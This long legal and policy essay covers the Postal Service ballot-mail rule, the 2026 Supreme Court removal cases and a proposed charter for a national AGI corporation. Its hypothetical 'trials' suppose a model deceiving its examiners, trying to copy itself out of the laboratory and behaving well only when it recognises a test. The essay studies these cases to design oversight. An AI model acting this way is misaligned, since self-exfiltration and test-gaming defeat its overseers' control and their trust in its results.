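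In *Trump v. California* (24 August 2026), the Supreme Court decided only whether the states had sued too early. The majority reasoned that the executive order did not require the states to do anything, and that they had no injury until a final rule existed, because the Service might have written a different rule or none at all. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, replied in dissent that the threat to the states was already real. She also stressed that the Court had not ruled that the President's plans were lawful.

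The majority described the order as "an internal directive from the President to his subordinates", but did not discuss the 1970 Act or consider whether the Postal Service counts as a subordinate. The government had argued before Talwani that the President may direct the whole executive branch, but she too left the question open, holding that she did not need to decide whether this included the Postal Service. In her view the order was unconstitutional whoever received it, because the Constitution gives the states and Congress, not the President, power over how federal elections work.

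By the time the Supreme Court decided the case, the Service had issued its rule, and the dispute shifted from the order to the rule. On 4 September Talwani blocked the rule's use in the coming elections. She found that it regulated elections rather than the mail, and that no law clearly allowed the Service to make compulsory rules for election mail.

The government had mostly avoided defending the order on its merits, but it now defended the rule. Sauer relied on the Service's general power to make rules for collecting, handling and delivering mail. The Service already has compulsory packaging rules for cremated remains and replica explosives, and he saw no reason to treat ballots differently. States do not have to use the mail for elections, but he argued that those that do must follow the Service's rules. He also relied on the Service's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, which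 meant that opponents could not attack the rule as arbitrary. Congress had granted the exemption to free postal managers from ordinary government procedure. Here it made a rule that began as a presidential order harder to challenge.

Sauer's comparison works well for the envelopes but is less convincing for the lists. A person who packs an urn wrongly can repack it, but if a state fails to upload its list in time, thousands of people may be unable to vote. Election officials told the courts that they could not make the changes before November. North Carolina had already begun mailing ballots when Sauer filed.

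On 14 September the Supreme Court refused to suspend Talwani's order, explaining in a single paragraph that the government was unlikely to succeed on the merits. According to Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks efforts to stop mail voting this fall* (2026), Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but thought the rule might be lawful if the states had more time. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissented. A second district judge, in Washington, had also ordered the Service to pause the rule.

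The decision kept the restrictions out of the midterm elections of 3 November but did not remove the rule. Talwani's order covered only the 2026 elections, and it let the Service and willing states continue some of their preparations. The courts have yet to decide whether the Service can use the rule in later elections.

### Steiner's account of why the Service complied

Steiner explained his reasoning on 4 September in *Statement from USPS Postmaster General David Steiner regarding concerns about ballot mail* (2026). He wrote that the Service is "an establishment within the Executive Branch" and should deliver the mail in a way that serves the policies of "policymakers". Because Trump's order had identified a need for new measures on ballots, Steiner considered it "fully appropriate" for the Service to help. He maintained that the Service had always acted within its legal powers and said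 it would accept the courts' decisions.

Steiner also argued that the rule was less radical than its critics believed. In 2024 the House of Representatives had voted 396 to 6 for a bill requiring barcodes and special envelopes. States alone would prepare the lists, and the Service would not check or change them. He compared the lists to the manifests that large customers already supply with their shipments. A whistleblower had warned that the Service was building the portal too quickly to test it properly. Steiner answered that teams were testing it continuously and would delay it if they found serious faults.

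Steiner's statement describes the envelope standards fairly, though the bill he mentioned had passed only one house. It is weaker on why the Service acted. The 1970 Act defines the Service as an *independent* establishment of the executive branch, but Steiner left out that word, as the Service did when it defended its role in the final rule. He also did not say which policymakers he meant. Under the Act they would be Congress, which writes postal law, and the governors, who direct the Service. In his explanation, Steiner instead gave the President a role that Congress had tried to take away in 1970.

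The Service is still part of the executive branch, and the President has a constitutional duty to see that federal law is carried out. Independent bodies often follow a President's policies voluntarily when they think they have the power to. Steiner also insisted he was not political, according to PBS News' *Postal Service leader tested by Trump's mail voting crackdown* (2026), though critics accused him of letting politicians interfere.

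The governors' for-cause protection made no difference in 2026 because none of them used it to refuse the President. In 1993 the governors wanted to file their brief and went to court to keep their seats. In 2026 all four governors had been appointed by a Democratic President. Three of the four could have dismissed Steiner, or the board could have told him to drop the rule, but he was still in office in late September.

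The governors may have agreed with Steiner about the law. They may also have doubted that their protection from removal would survive, after Trump's reported plan to remove them in 2025 and the Supreme Court's ruling for him in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June. That ruling cannot explain the original decision to comply, because the Service had published its proposal four weeks earlier. There is no good evidence that Trump threatened any governor over the ballots. The states and voting groups that stopped the rule were outside the Service and did not depend on the President.

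### Losses, borrowing and the request to Congress

The Service was also short of money, which gave it another reason to stay on good terms with the President and Congress. Americans now send less than half as much first-class mail as they did in 2001, while the number of addresses grows every year. From 2007 the Service also had to pay about $5.5 billion a year towards its retirees' future health care. It stopped making these payments in 2012, the year its debt reached the $15 billion cap. Congress cancelled the requirement in 2022, but the Service kept losing money, including $9.5 billion in the 2024 financial year and $9 billion in 2025.

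The borrowing cap gives politicians influence that the rules on dismissal do not limit. In 2020 Congress allowed the Service to borrow another $10 billion from the Treasury during the pandemic. Before agreeing to the terms, the Treasury obtained the right to see the Service's largest contracts with private shippers. That August Trump said openly that he opposed more money for the Service because it would help people vote by mail. Congress later dropped the requirement to repay the loan.

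Steiner told Congress that the Service would run out of cash within 12 months if nothing changed. According to NALC, the letter carriers' union, he blamed falling mail volume, unfair pension charges, limits on how the Service can invest its retirement funds, and a borrowing cap that Congress had not raised for decades. He called raising the cap an "easy action" that would buy time to decide what the Service should do in future. A higher cap would not reduce the losses, and the Service would have to pay interest on the new debt.

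The forecasts then changed quickly. In June, Michigan Public reported that the Service expected its cash to last until at least 2031. By the end of August, the Service was again at risk of running out, according to *‘Not our decision,’ USPS chief says, as agency faces mail-in voting lawsuits* (Heckman, 2026). This change suggests that when the cash runs out depends less on how much mail people send than on which bills the Service has to pay and when.

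Heckman reports that the Service asked Congress to choose between providing money every year and accepting a package of savings that might include closing post offices and delivering on fewer days. Members of Congress have resisted closures for decades because every post office is in a member's district. Yearly appropriations would be easier to defend to voters but would restore the control over postal spending that Congress gave up in 1970. A year before the request, Steiner had told his employees that he did not want the Service to depend on appropriations.

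## Whether Congress can still protect a corporation's directors from dismissal

The clause that protects the Postal Service's governors from dismissal without cause may no longer be constitutional. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, although Congress had allowed dismissal only for cause. The same day it held that Congress may protect the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, from such dismissal. The Court has not decided which rule applies to a corporation that delivers mail, sells electricity or builds reactors.

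### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds the law allowed. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that upheld the same limits on removing FTC members.

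The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts started from Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to one President and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Roberts reasoned that the President cannot do this alone and needs officers to act for him. If those officers could use his power against his wishes, he would no longer control it, and voters would not know whom to blame. Roberts concluded that the President must be able to dismiss them at will. Roberts also relied on the debates of 1789, when the first Congress created the first departments, and on *Myers*, the 1926 case about a postmaster.

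Roberts rejected the 1935 view that the FTC's work was not executive. He wrote that an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". The FTC does this by making binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own proceedings and suing them in federal court. It administers about 80 statutes.

Roberts accepted that an agency with "no part of the executive power" might fall outside the rule, and that Congress does not give such power to every body it creates. His examples were the Boy Scouts, Georgetown University and a society of florists, which all have charters from Congress. He also left open whether the rule covers judges on the Tax Court and similar bodies, or officials whose work has traditionally been outside the executive branch. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join this part of the opinion, so it had only five votes. None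 of the opinions in the case discusses the Postal Service, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) or government corporations as a group.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. In her account, the House debated in 1789 whether the Senate had to consent to a dismissal, not whether Congress could limit the grounds for dismissal. She is more convincing than Roberts about what the House voted on. But James Madison, who led the winning side, said that the legislature had no right to "diminish or modify" the President's power, and Roberts gave that statement great weight.

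Sotomayor also objected that the majority had not explained where executive power ends. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad". The Congressional Research Service thinks that the long-term effect is hard to predict, but that similar clauses protecting members of dozens of other agencies are now legally vulnerable.

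### The exception for the Federal Reserve

Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in August 2025. William Pulte, the regulator who also chairs Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause".

The Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to let Cook stay in office while she challenged her dismissal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The majority held that Trump should first have given her notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, though perhaps only in writing. It did not decide whether the accusations were true or would justify dismissing her.

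The government had not disputed that Congress could protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal. Thomas raised the point in his dissent, and Roberts answered it for the majority with the history of the first and second Banks of the United States, both chartered corporations. Private shareholders chose all of the first Bank's directors and most of the second's. He traced the tradition back further to the Bank of North America, which was older than the Constitution. The government owned part of that bank, but its directors answered only to private shareholders. Roberts concluded that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy free from political interference and that the Federal Reserve continues their practice.

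This history offers only weak support for protecting the directors of government corporations from dismissal. Early Congresses entrusted a public task to corporations most of whose directors the President could not dismiss, but those directors were protected because shareholders had elected them. The President could dismiss the few he appointed to the second Bank, and he appoints every Federal Reserve governor, so the old banks are a poor precedent even for the Federal Reserve. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions and thought the history needed more than a few paragraphs. A Brookings commentary called Roberts's account superficial.

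A corporation with some private owners might find more support in the Court's earlier order of May 2025, which called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", as Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) reported. If the exception rested on private ownership, other partly private corporations could claim it too. But the decision in Cook's case relied on the special history of central banking, which a power company or a laboratory does not share.

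The Congressional Research Service suggests that courts may now look for similar examples from the founding era when they consider other bodies. That would hurt the Postal Service's case for protecting its directors, because Congress set up a federal Post Office in 1789 and put the postmaster general under the President's direction.

The postal governors could still benefit from *Cook* if their protection survives. The courts did not settle in 1993 whether disobeying the President was "cause" for dismissing a governor. In *Cook* the government argued that cause covered any concern the President had about an official's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. The majority rejected this as too lenient and wanted a substantial threshold that took into account, among other things, how serious the misconduct was and how closely it related to the official's duties. A policy disagreement would probably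 not meet that test. But the majority justified the threshold by the Federal Reserve's special status, so a court might accept a lower one for postal governors.

### Why a private label does not settle the question

Congress cannot avoid these cases just by declaring a corporation private. In *Lebron*, the 1995 case that brought Amtrak under the Bill of Rights, the artist Michael Lebron had arranged to show a political work on a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station. Amtrak refused to display it. It argued that its charter made it a private company, so it did not have to respect his right of free speech.

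Justice Antonin Scalia replied that Congress's label settles only the questions that Congress controls, such as whether Amtrak must follow the ordinary laws on federal agencies. It cannot settle what the Constitution requires. Scalia treated a corporation as part of the government, at least for individual rights, if it meets three conditions:

- The government created it by a special law.
- It serves governmental objectives.
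- The government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

The TVA meets all three conditions, but Comsat did not meet the last.

The Court extended this reasoning beyond individual rights in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015). A 2008 law had required Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to jointly write punctuality standards for passenger trains. Freight railways own most of the track Amtrak uses, and those that delayed its trains could be investigated and ordered to pay damages. The freight railways argued that Congress had unlawfully given regulatory power to a private company.

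The justices held unanimously that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose as well. Justice Anthony Kennedy looked at who controlled it in practice. The government held most of Amtrak's stock and gave it more than $1 billion a year, and the President appointed seven of its nine directors. Kennedy also noted the executive branch's view that the President could dismiss those seven without cause. But the freight railways won on another ground the next year, when an appeals court held that Congress could not let a self-interested business regulate its competitors. Congress therefore has a separate reason not to give regulatory power to a corporation that sells goods or services.

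Under the Amtrak cases, a court can ask whether a government corporation's directors use executive power, whatever the charter says, though the cases do not establish that every director does. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), for example, the Court struck down protection from dismissal for the members of a board that supervises company auditors. Congress had set up the board as a private non-profit corporation, but both sides accepted that it was part of the government under *Lebron*. However, its members could investigate and punish auditors, so they had much more power over private parties than a manufacturer's directors would.

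*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) concerned an agency whose work is closer to that of a business. The Court held that the President could dismiss the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) at will, and it also upheld the profit sweep at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A lawyer appointed by the Court to defend the director's protection argued that the agency acts as a private party when it runs a failed company. Justice Samuel Alito rejected this argument because the agency's powers come from a special statute. The director must interpret that statute to decide what to do, which Alito considered a form of executing the law. He added that the President's control matters even when an agency affects people only indirectly, as the FHFA does through the mortgage market.

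By this reasoning, the directors of almost any government corporation execute the law, because they must interpret its charter. But the FHFA also regulated the two companies, so the Court did not have to rule on a body that only runs a business.

### A corporation that only builds and sells

The best candidate for protection would be a corporation that builds power stations and sells electricity under contract. It would have no power to make rules for other people, judge cases, impose fines or take land. The President would appoint its directors for fixed terms and could dismiss them only for cause.

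Lawyers for those directors could point out that the corporation has none of the three powers that made the FTC executive. Its customers choose to buy from it, and it enforces contracts in court as any company does. They could also cite *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), in which a man injured by a fallen power line sued the TVA. The Supreme Court distinguished the TVA's governmental work from its commercial work and held that people could sue over the commercial work much as they could sue a private power company. The lawyers could argue that if selling electricity is ordinary business in an injury suit, it should not count as executive power when the President wants to dismiss a director.

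Each of these points has a good answer. Roberts wrote that acting against private parties is executive, but he did not say that everything else is non-executive. The postmaster in *Myers* managed a post office, and the Court has just reaffirmed the President's power to dismiss such an official. Even Slaughter's lawyer accepted that this postmaster had to be removable at will. *Thacker* concerned whether Congress had allowed the lawsuit, not who must control the directors. The Boy Scouts are a weak comparison for a government-owned corporation whose directors the President chooses.

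Historical precedent also supports the President's power to dismiss directors. The federal government began making muskets in the 1790s in armories under the War Department. The appeals court that rejected Arthur Morgan's claim in 1940 treated the TVA as part of the executive branch, although the TVA sold electricity and did not regulate companies as the FTC does.

A more recent case suggests that judges may define executive power broadly. Congress set up the United States Institute of Peace in 1984 as a non-profit corporation for research, training and mediation in foreign conflicts, and limited the President's power to dismiss its directors. Trump dismissed most of them in March 2025. A district judge ruled for the directors, but that June an appeals court suspended her ruling because it thought the institute probably used substantial executive power abroad. The suspension was only preliminary,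 and courts give the President particular freedom in foreign affairs. Still, the court suspended the ruling even though the institute could not regulate or punish anybody.

The President would therefore probably win a case about a wholly owned corporation, even one that only built and sold things. Real corporations would be easier cases because they also have governmental powers. The TVA can take private land for its projects, and anyone building a dock or other structure along its rivers needs its approval. The Postal Service has inspectors who investigate crimes, and in 2026 it tried to impose binding rules on states that mail ballots.

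Congress could protect directors more safely by letting private shareholders elect most of them, as at Comsat. Those directors would not be the President's appointees, so a court would have less reason to treat them as his subordinates. But the government would lose its majority on the board and much of its control over the corporation.

A board can also shield its chief executive, as the TVA's does, but only as long as the board resists the President. *Slaughter* also left open whether the President may directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under other officials. Good Authority raises the same question about the heads of the twelve regional Federal Reserve banks, whom a 2019 Justice Department analysis classed as inferior officers.

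In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that impeachment is the only way Congress may remove an officer who executes the laws. If TVA directors are such officers, the clause in the TVA's charter that lets the two houses dismiss a director by resolution is probably invalid.

### What Congress can use instead

If Congress adds a for-cause clause and the Court finds it unconstitutional, the Court will normally strike out only that clause and leave the rest of the statute in force. The President could then control the directors of a corporation to which Congress had given great power on the understanding that they were independent. Congress could reduce this risk by writing into the charter that certain powers end if a court strikes down the clause.

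The Congressional Research Service lists several other tools. One is a quorum rule, which prevents a President from dismissing most of a board and governing through the one or two members who remain. It also gives the Senate influence, because the board may be unable to act until the Senate confirms new members. But a quorum rule cannot stop a President who does not mind if the corporation does nothing new. The TVA's board could not make major decisions for nine months after Trump's dismissals in 2025, and then his appointees took over. A board can also delegate so much to its managers that the lack of a quorum hardly restrains them.

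Congress could require more than a simple majority for important decisions. This works best on a board with party limits, where the President's appointees would need at least one vote from outside his party. Suppose a board has nine seats, no more than five members may belong to one party, and major decisions need a two-thirds vote. If the rule counts only members in office, the President can dismiss the other four and let the five from his party decide everything. Requiring six votes regardless of vacancies would prevent this. But it would also let four members block urgent decisions, and a President may still find a sympathetic nominee outside his party.

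Limits on how many members may belong to one party do little to keep a board bipartisan unless the law also restricts dismissals. No more than three of the FTC's five members may belong to the same party, but Trump's dismissals left only Republicans on the commission.

Senate confirmation gives the Senate a say in who joins a board but does not protect directors from dismissal afterwards. It is a weak check when the President's party holds the Senate, as it did when the Senate confirmed Trump's TVA nominees in 2025. When the other party holds the Senate, rejecting nominees may leave the board without a quorum. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could also require confirmation for inferior officers. Requiring it for a corporation's chief executive could backfire, because the Constitution would then give the President the power to nominate that officer and the board would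 lose its right to choose.

Required procedures would apply no matter who sat on the board. Congress can make a corporation publish its plans, consult the public and give reasons, and can let outsiders sue if it does not. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set such general rules. But the procedures take time, and a determined board can follow every step and still do what the President wants. They also suit regulations better than business decisions, such as which reactor to build or which customer to supply. For that reason, Congress has often exempted corporations from them, as it did the Postal Service.

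Congress could also give the corporation fewer powers. A President cannot misuse a power the corporation does not have, and courts would be more likely to uphold the directors' protection from dismissal if the directors had no authority over private parties. However, the corporation may then be unable to do what Congress created it for.

Congress would need to set these limits in the original charter. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, warned that a President will usually veto a law that takes power away from him. Congress can grant a power with a simple majority in each house and the President's signature, but may need two-thirds of each house to override a veto and take it back.

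## Chartering a national AGI project as a federal corporation

In 2020 Donald Trump dismissed two TVA directors in a dispute over outsourcing jobs. A President would have far more reason to want control of a corporation building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. No leading proposal would put AGI in a government corporation, but several include parts of a charter, such as a board whose powers come from an Act of Congress.

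### Proposals for a state role

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

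Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should centralise AGI. The main safeguard would be a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or forbid training larger models and using them inside the project. Before each major step, staff would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence that the step is safe, and the board could approve the step only by a supermajority.

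The research organisation Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, which would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67 percent of the votes, just over the two-thirds required.

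*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI to private companies and encouraging people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. The host government could block dangerous products but would promise not to nationalise the companies. Bostrom calls this a kind of "dual veto" because both the company and the government would have substantial power.

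On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a new cabinet-level agency that would monitor advanced AI and supervise the destruction of any banned system, but would not build AI itself. The ban covers systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it would apparently make a national AGI project illegal too.

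Another draft bill from Sanders, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), comes closer to a charter. It would make each large AI company issue enough new shares to give the government half of the company's equity. A commission inside the Treasury would vote the government's shares and put representatives on company boards. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for going further.

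The Trump administration has so far used departments and informal arrangements for AI projects. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission's 278 projects, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). In October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which deals with AI companies and answers to him and his chief of staff. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no budget and no basis in statute.

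Some people want to revive the TVA's model to supply AI with electricity. *Federal Anchor Transmission* (Stafford, 2026), for example, proposes that the federal government build power stations as it did in the New Deal, partly to supply data centres. Using the model to develop AI itself would require a very different charter.

### Purpose and powers

If Congress chartered a single wholly owned corporation to build AGI, it could give the corporation a broad purpose, such as developing AGI for the benefit of the American people. A broad purpose would let the corporation adapt as the technology changed, but its directors would have to choose among military, commercial and scientific aims. The TVA's first directors fought over a similar choice between planning and cheap power.

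A safer charter would limit the corporation to building and testing AI systems and supplying them to customers that Congress had approved. It would also let the corporation slow down or abandon the project if it could not show that the next step was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse treats this option as essential because nobody yet knows how hard it will be to control systems more capable than people. The limits on the corporation's activities would cause delays, since Congress would have to pass a new law for each use it had not foreseen.

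The corporation should have no power over other AI developers. Forethought wants member countries to ban large training runs outside the joint project. A separate agency should enforce any such ban, because an appeals court ruled in the dispute over Amtrak that a self-interested business may not regulate its competitors.

### The board

The draft charter puts a board in charge of the project because a President could take over from a single administrator with one dismissal. A single administrator would, however, be easier to hold responsible, which is why President Truman put one in charge of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation in 1951. The board would have seven members with five-year terms, no more than four of them from one party, as in the wealth fund bill, and the terms would be staggered. The directors would work full-time, because a decision about a training run cannot wait for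 a quarterly meeting, but they would appoint a separate chief executive, as the TVA's board has done since 2006.

Finding qualified directors would be difficult. The wealth fund bill excludes anyone who has worked for a large AI company in the previous two years, and bars commissioners from joining one for five years after they serve. Such rules reduce conflicts of interest, but they exclude many of the people who understand the most advanced systems.

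A strong general reputation in AI is not enough, either. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. The paper suggests recruiting from independent research groups, such as METR, and from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. Congress could also reserve some seats for people who have tested other dangerous technologies.

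The wealth fund bill would require the President to choose all seven members from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. That would give Congress more influence, but it may well be unconstitutional, because the Constitution gives the President the power to nominate. An advisory list would be safer, like the one the National Academy of Sciences keeps for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of nuclear weapons plants.

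### Dismissal and quorum

The wealth fund bill would let the President remove commissioners only for cause. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, courts would probably strike down a similar clause in the charter of a wholly owned AGI corporation.

The draft charter instead assumes that the President can dismiss directors at will, and is designed to make dismissals less useful. Five directors would have to approve each larger training run, each important new use and each release of a model, however many seats were vacant. If the President dismissed three of the seven directors, the remaining four could approve none of these. Because no more than four directors may come from one party, at least one of the five votes would have to come from outside that party.

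The quorum would also be five. When the TVA lacked a quorum in 2025, its managers could continue existing operations. That is sensible for a power station, but an AGI project's existing operations may be its main danger. Under the draft, large training runs would stop within a day of the board losing its quorum, and no AI system would get new permissions. Managers could keep the data centres secure and continue low-risk uses that the board had already approved.

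Under this rule, a President could freeze the project by leaving board seats empty, or a Senate majority could by refusing to confirm anyone, while foreign rivals carried on. The TVA's board lacked a quorum for nine months, and an AI project could lose its lead in that time.

### Money and subsidiaries

Forethought estimates that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Yearly appropriations would give Congress chances to stop the project, as Parliament had with the UK Atomic Energy Authority. But chip makers and power companies need multi-year commitments. Self-financing would be faster, although it helped the TVA start ten reactors it never finished.

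Congress could compromise by funding the corporation in stages, several years at a time. The corporation would receive the money for a larger stage only after the board had accepted the safety case for that stage. It would keep a fixed reserve from its sales and pay the rest to the Treasury. It could borrow only from the Treasury, under a cap, so that private lenders would not expect a rescue the way Fannie Mae's lenders did. Congress should also name the corporation in the Government Corporation Control Act, so that the Act's rules on budgets and audits apply to it.

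The corporation might want subsidiaries to own data centres, design chips or generate electricity. Senator Taft objected in 1940 that Congress would lose sight of the wartime subsidiaries, and the same objection would apply to a general power to create them. The draft would allow subsidiaries only for data centres and electricity, and would hold them to the same inspection and disclosure rules as the corporation. Those rules would also have to cover contractors, or managers could avoid them by contracting out dangerous work.

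### Directions from the President

British ministers seldom used their formal power to direct public corporations because a private request was easier. To discourage such requests, the draft would allow the President to direct the AGI corporation only in writing and with a statement of the legal basis. Every director and the outside inspectors would receive a copy at once, and the responsible congressional committees within two days. Employees could ignore any other instruction from the White House.

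Hastings-Woodhouse would make only one exception, allowing the President to halt a training run immediately, for example during a diplomatic crisis with a country alarmed by American progress.

Congress already requires the President to approve covert action abroad in writing and to report it to the intelligence committees. That precedent weakens the argument a President might make that Congress cannot control how he instructs his own officers. A similar rule for the corporation would do little about private pressure on a director who wants to keep the job.

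### Inspection and disclosure

Parliament exempted the UK Atomic Energy Authority from the licensing law that applied to everyone else's reactors. Congress could avoid that mistake by requiring the AGI corporation to hold a licence from a separate safety regulator. The regulator would keep inspectors permanently on site, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both already commissioned an outside evaluator, METR, to test their models, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that under the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026, an evaluator cannot block a model's deployment. Inspectors at a national project would need the power to stop a training run or a release until the board had heard from them. They would also need to see the raw test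 results instead of relying on managers' summaries.

Hastings-Woodhouse would add a special inspector general to examine whether the project's safety methods work, and a separate team to estimate the risk of each step. All of these people would need access to valuable secrets, which increases the danger of theft. Many would probably have to come from the corporation itself, since few others would have the skills. The President could also dismiss the regulator's head, so GAO should have the same access. GAO reports to Congress, and the President cannot dismiss its head.

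*Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that military and intelligence uses of AI could do the most permanent damage, yet the public will probably see the fewest records of them. The paper distinguishes information about governance from information about capabilities, and recommends that AI companies publish the governance information, including a register of decisions. A national project could likewise publish its spending, its directors' votes and the number of times staff had stopped work, while keeping its model designs secret.

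Some of this would still help a foreign rival, since a vote to approve a much larger model reveals that the project has made progress. The draft would therefore let the board delay publication for up to a year. The full committees of Congress would see everything immediately, so that a President could not suppress an accident report as Macmillan did after the Windscale fire.

### Termination

A permanent charter would be hard to repeal, because a President who liked the corporation could veto the repeal. The draft charter would instead expire after eight years, so either house could then end the project by refusing to renew it. Forethought also describes its treaty as temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But managers might take more risks as the charter's expiry date approached, to have a success to show Congress.

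Closing the corporation would be harder than selling the government's wartime rubber plants, because a trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, that people can copy quickly. The charter should forbid anyone to sell or transfer the weights without a new law and require the inspectors to supervise their storage or deletion.

### Trial 1: the President orders an unlawful use

Suppose the President orders the corporation to use its best model to search Americans' private messages for political opponents. The order has to be in writing, so the inspectors and Congress learn of it. The directors think the order is unlawful and refuse to approve the new use.

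The President dismisses four of the seven directors, probably lawfully. The three who remain cannot approve the order even if they want to. The President cannot appoint temporary directors, because the federal law on acting officials does not cover the boards of government corporations. New directors need the Senate's consent, which gives Congress and the press some time to react.

An impatient President would probably bypass the board. He could order the chief executive to act, or use a copy of the model that the corporation had already supplied to the Defense Department. The charter would not stop him from using that copy unless the corporation also controlled what customers could do with its systems. Forethought suggests a technical safeguard for its coalition: each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the countries would have to agree before anyone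 could unlock the model. In a national project, the board, the regulator and GAO could share the keys in a similar way. But once somebody had unlocked a model for normal work, the keys would no longer control its use.

Outsiders stopped the Postal Service's ballot rule in 2026 because they could read the rule and sue. The targets of a secret search, however, might never learn of it. The charter would therefore delay an unlawful order and leave evidence of it, but could not reliably prevent it.

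### Trial 2: dismissals during a dangerous training run

Suppose the corporation is three months into its largest training run when the President dismisses three directors over an unrelated dispute. Tests have begun to show that the model can deceive its examiners. Only four directors remain, too few to hold a valid vote on whether to continue the run.

The draft charter requires managers to stop the training run within a day, whereas under the TVA's rules they could have argued that it was an existing operation. Hastings-Woodhouse considers stopping a run technically simple, and staff can save the partly trained model and resume later. The charter should define a large run by the amount of computing it uses, so that managers cannot avoid the rule by calling the model safe.

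The rule would also give the directors a little protection, because a President who wanted results would hesitate to dismiss anyone during an important run. The rule would not deter a President who wanted to close the project, but stopping is the less dangerous mistake unless a more reckless rival is close behind.

Stopping the run would leave the corporation's earlier models in operation. If they were helping to run the data centres or test new systems, switching them off suddenly could cause other failures. The board would need to approve a shutdown plan for each model before allowing its use.

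### Trial 3: managers hide a safety failure

In the last case, a model tries to copy itself out of the laboratory during a test. With a funding decision near, the managers report to the board that the model passed.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff, including the engineer who saw the test, stop a training run at once. Extending the pause would require more senior approval. Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production line stop work over a fault. The engineer could also file a formal dissent through a representative, who would keep the engineer's name secret. A panel from outside the engineer's chain of command would then have to resolve the dissent.

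For emergencies, the paper proposes a version of CRITIC, the system that sends urgent intelligence warnings to the President. In CRITIC's first year, the time such a warning took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

These protections may be weaker in practice. If only five people saw the test, managers could easily guess who had complained. They might then withdraw the engineer's security clearance, which would do as much damage as dismissal. Even in the less secret nuclear power industry, the TVA moved William DeFord to a lesser job in 1980 after he spoke to nuclear inspectors. The draft would stop managers from changing the clearance of anyone who had filed a dissent without the outside regulator's agreement.

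The charter handles this case better than it handles an unlawful order, because the board and the President may both want to know the truth. If they don't, the inspectors can still report directly to Congress. Either way, the inspectors must see the original results. Even then, a model that could recognise a test and behave well during it might deceive them and everyone else.

### Money, staff and secrecy

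A successful AGI corporation could earn far more than a power company or a postal service. If it had to pay its surplus to the Treasury, it couldn't finance new projects by itself, but Congress might come to depend on the money. According to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), OpenAI has offered the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. At that valuation, half of the company would be worth $426 billion.

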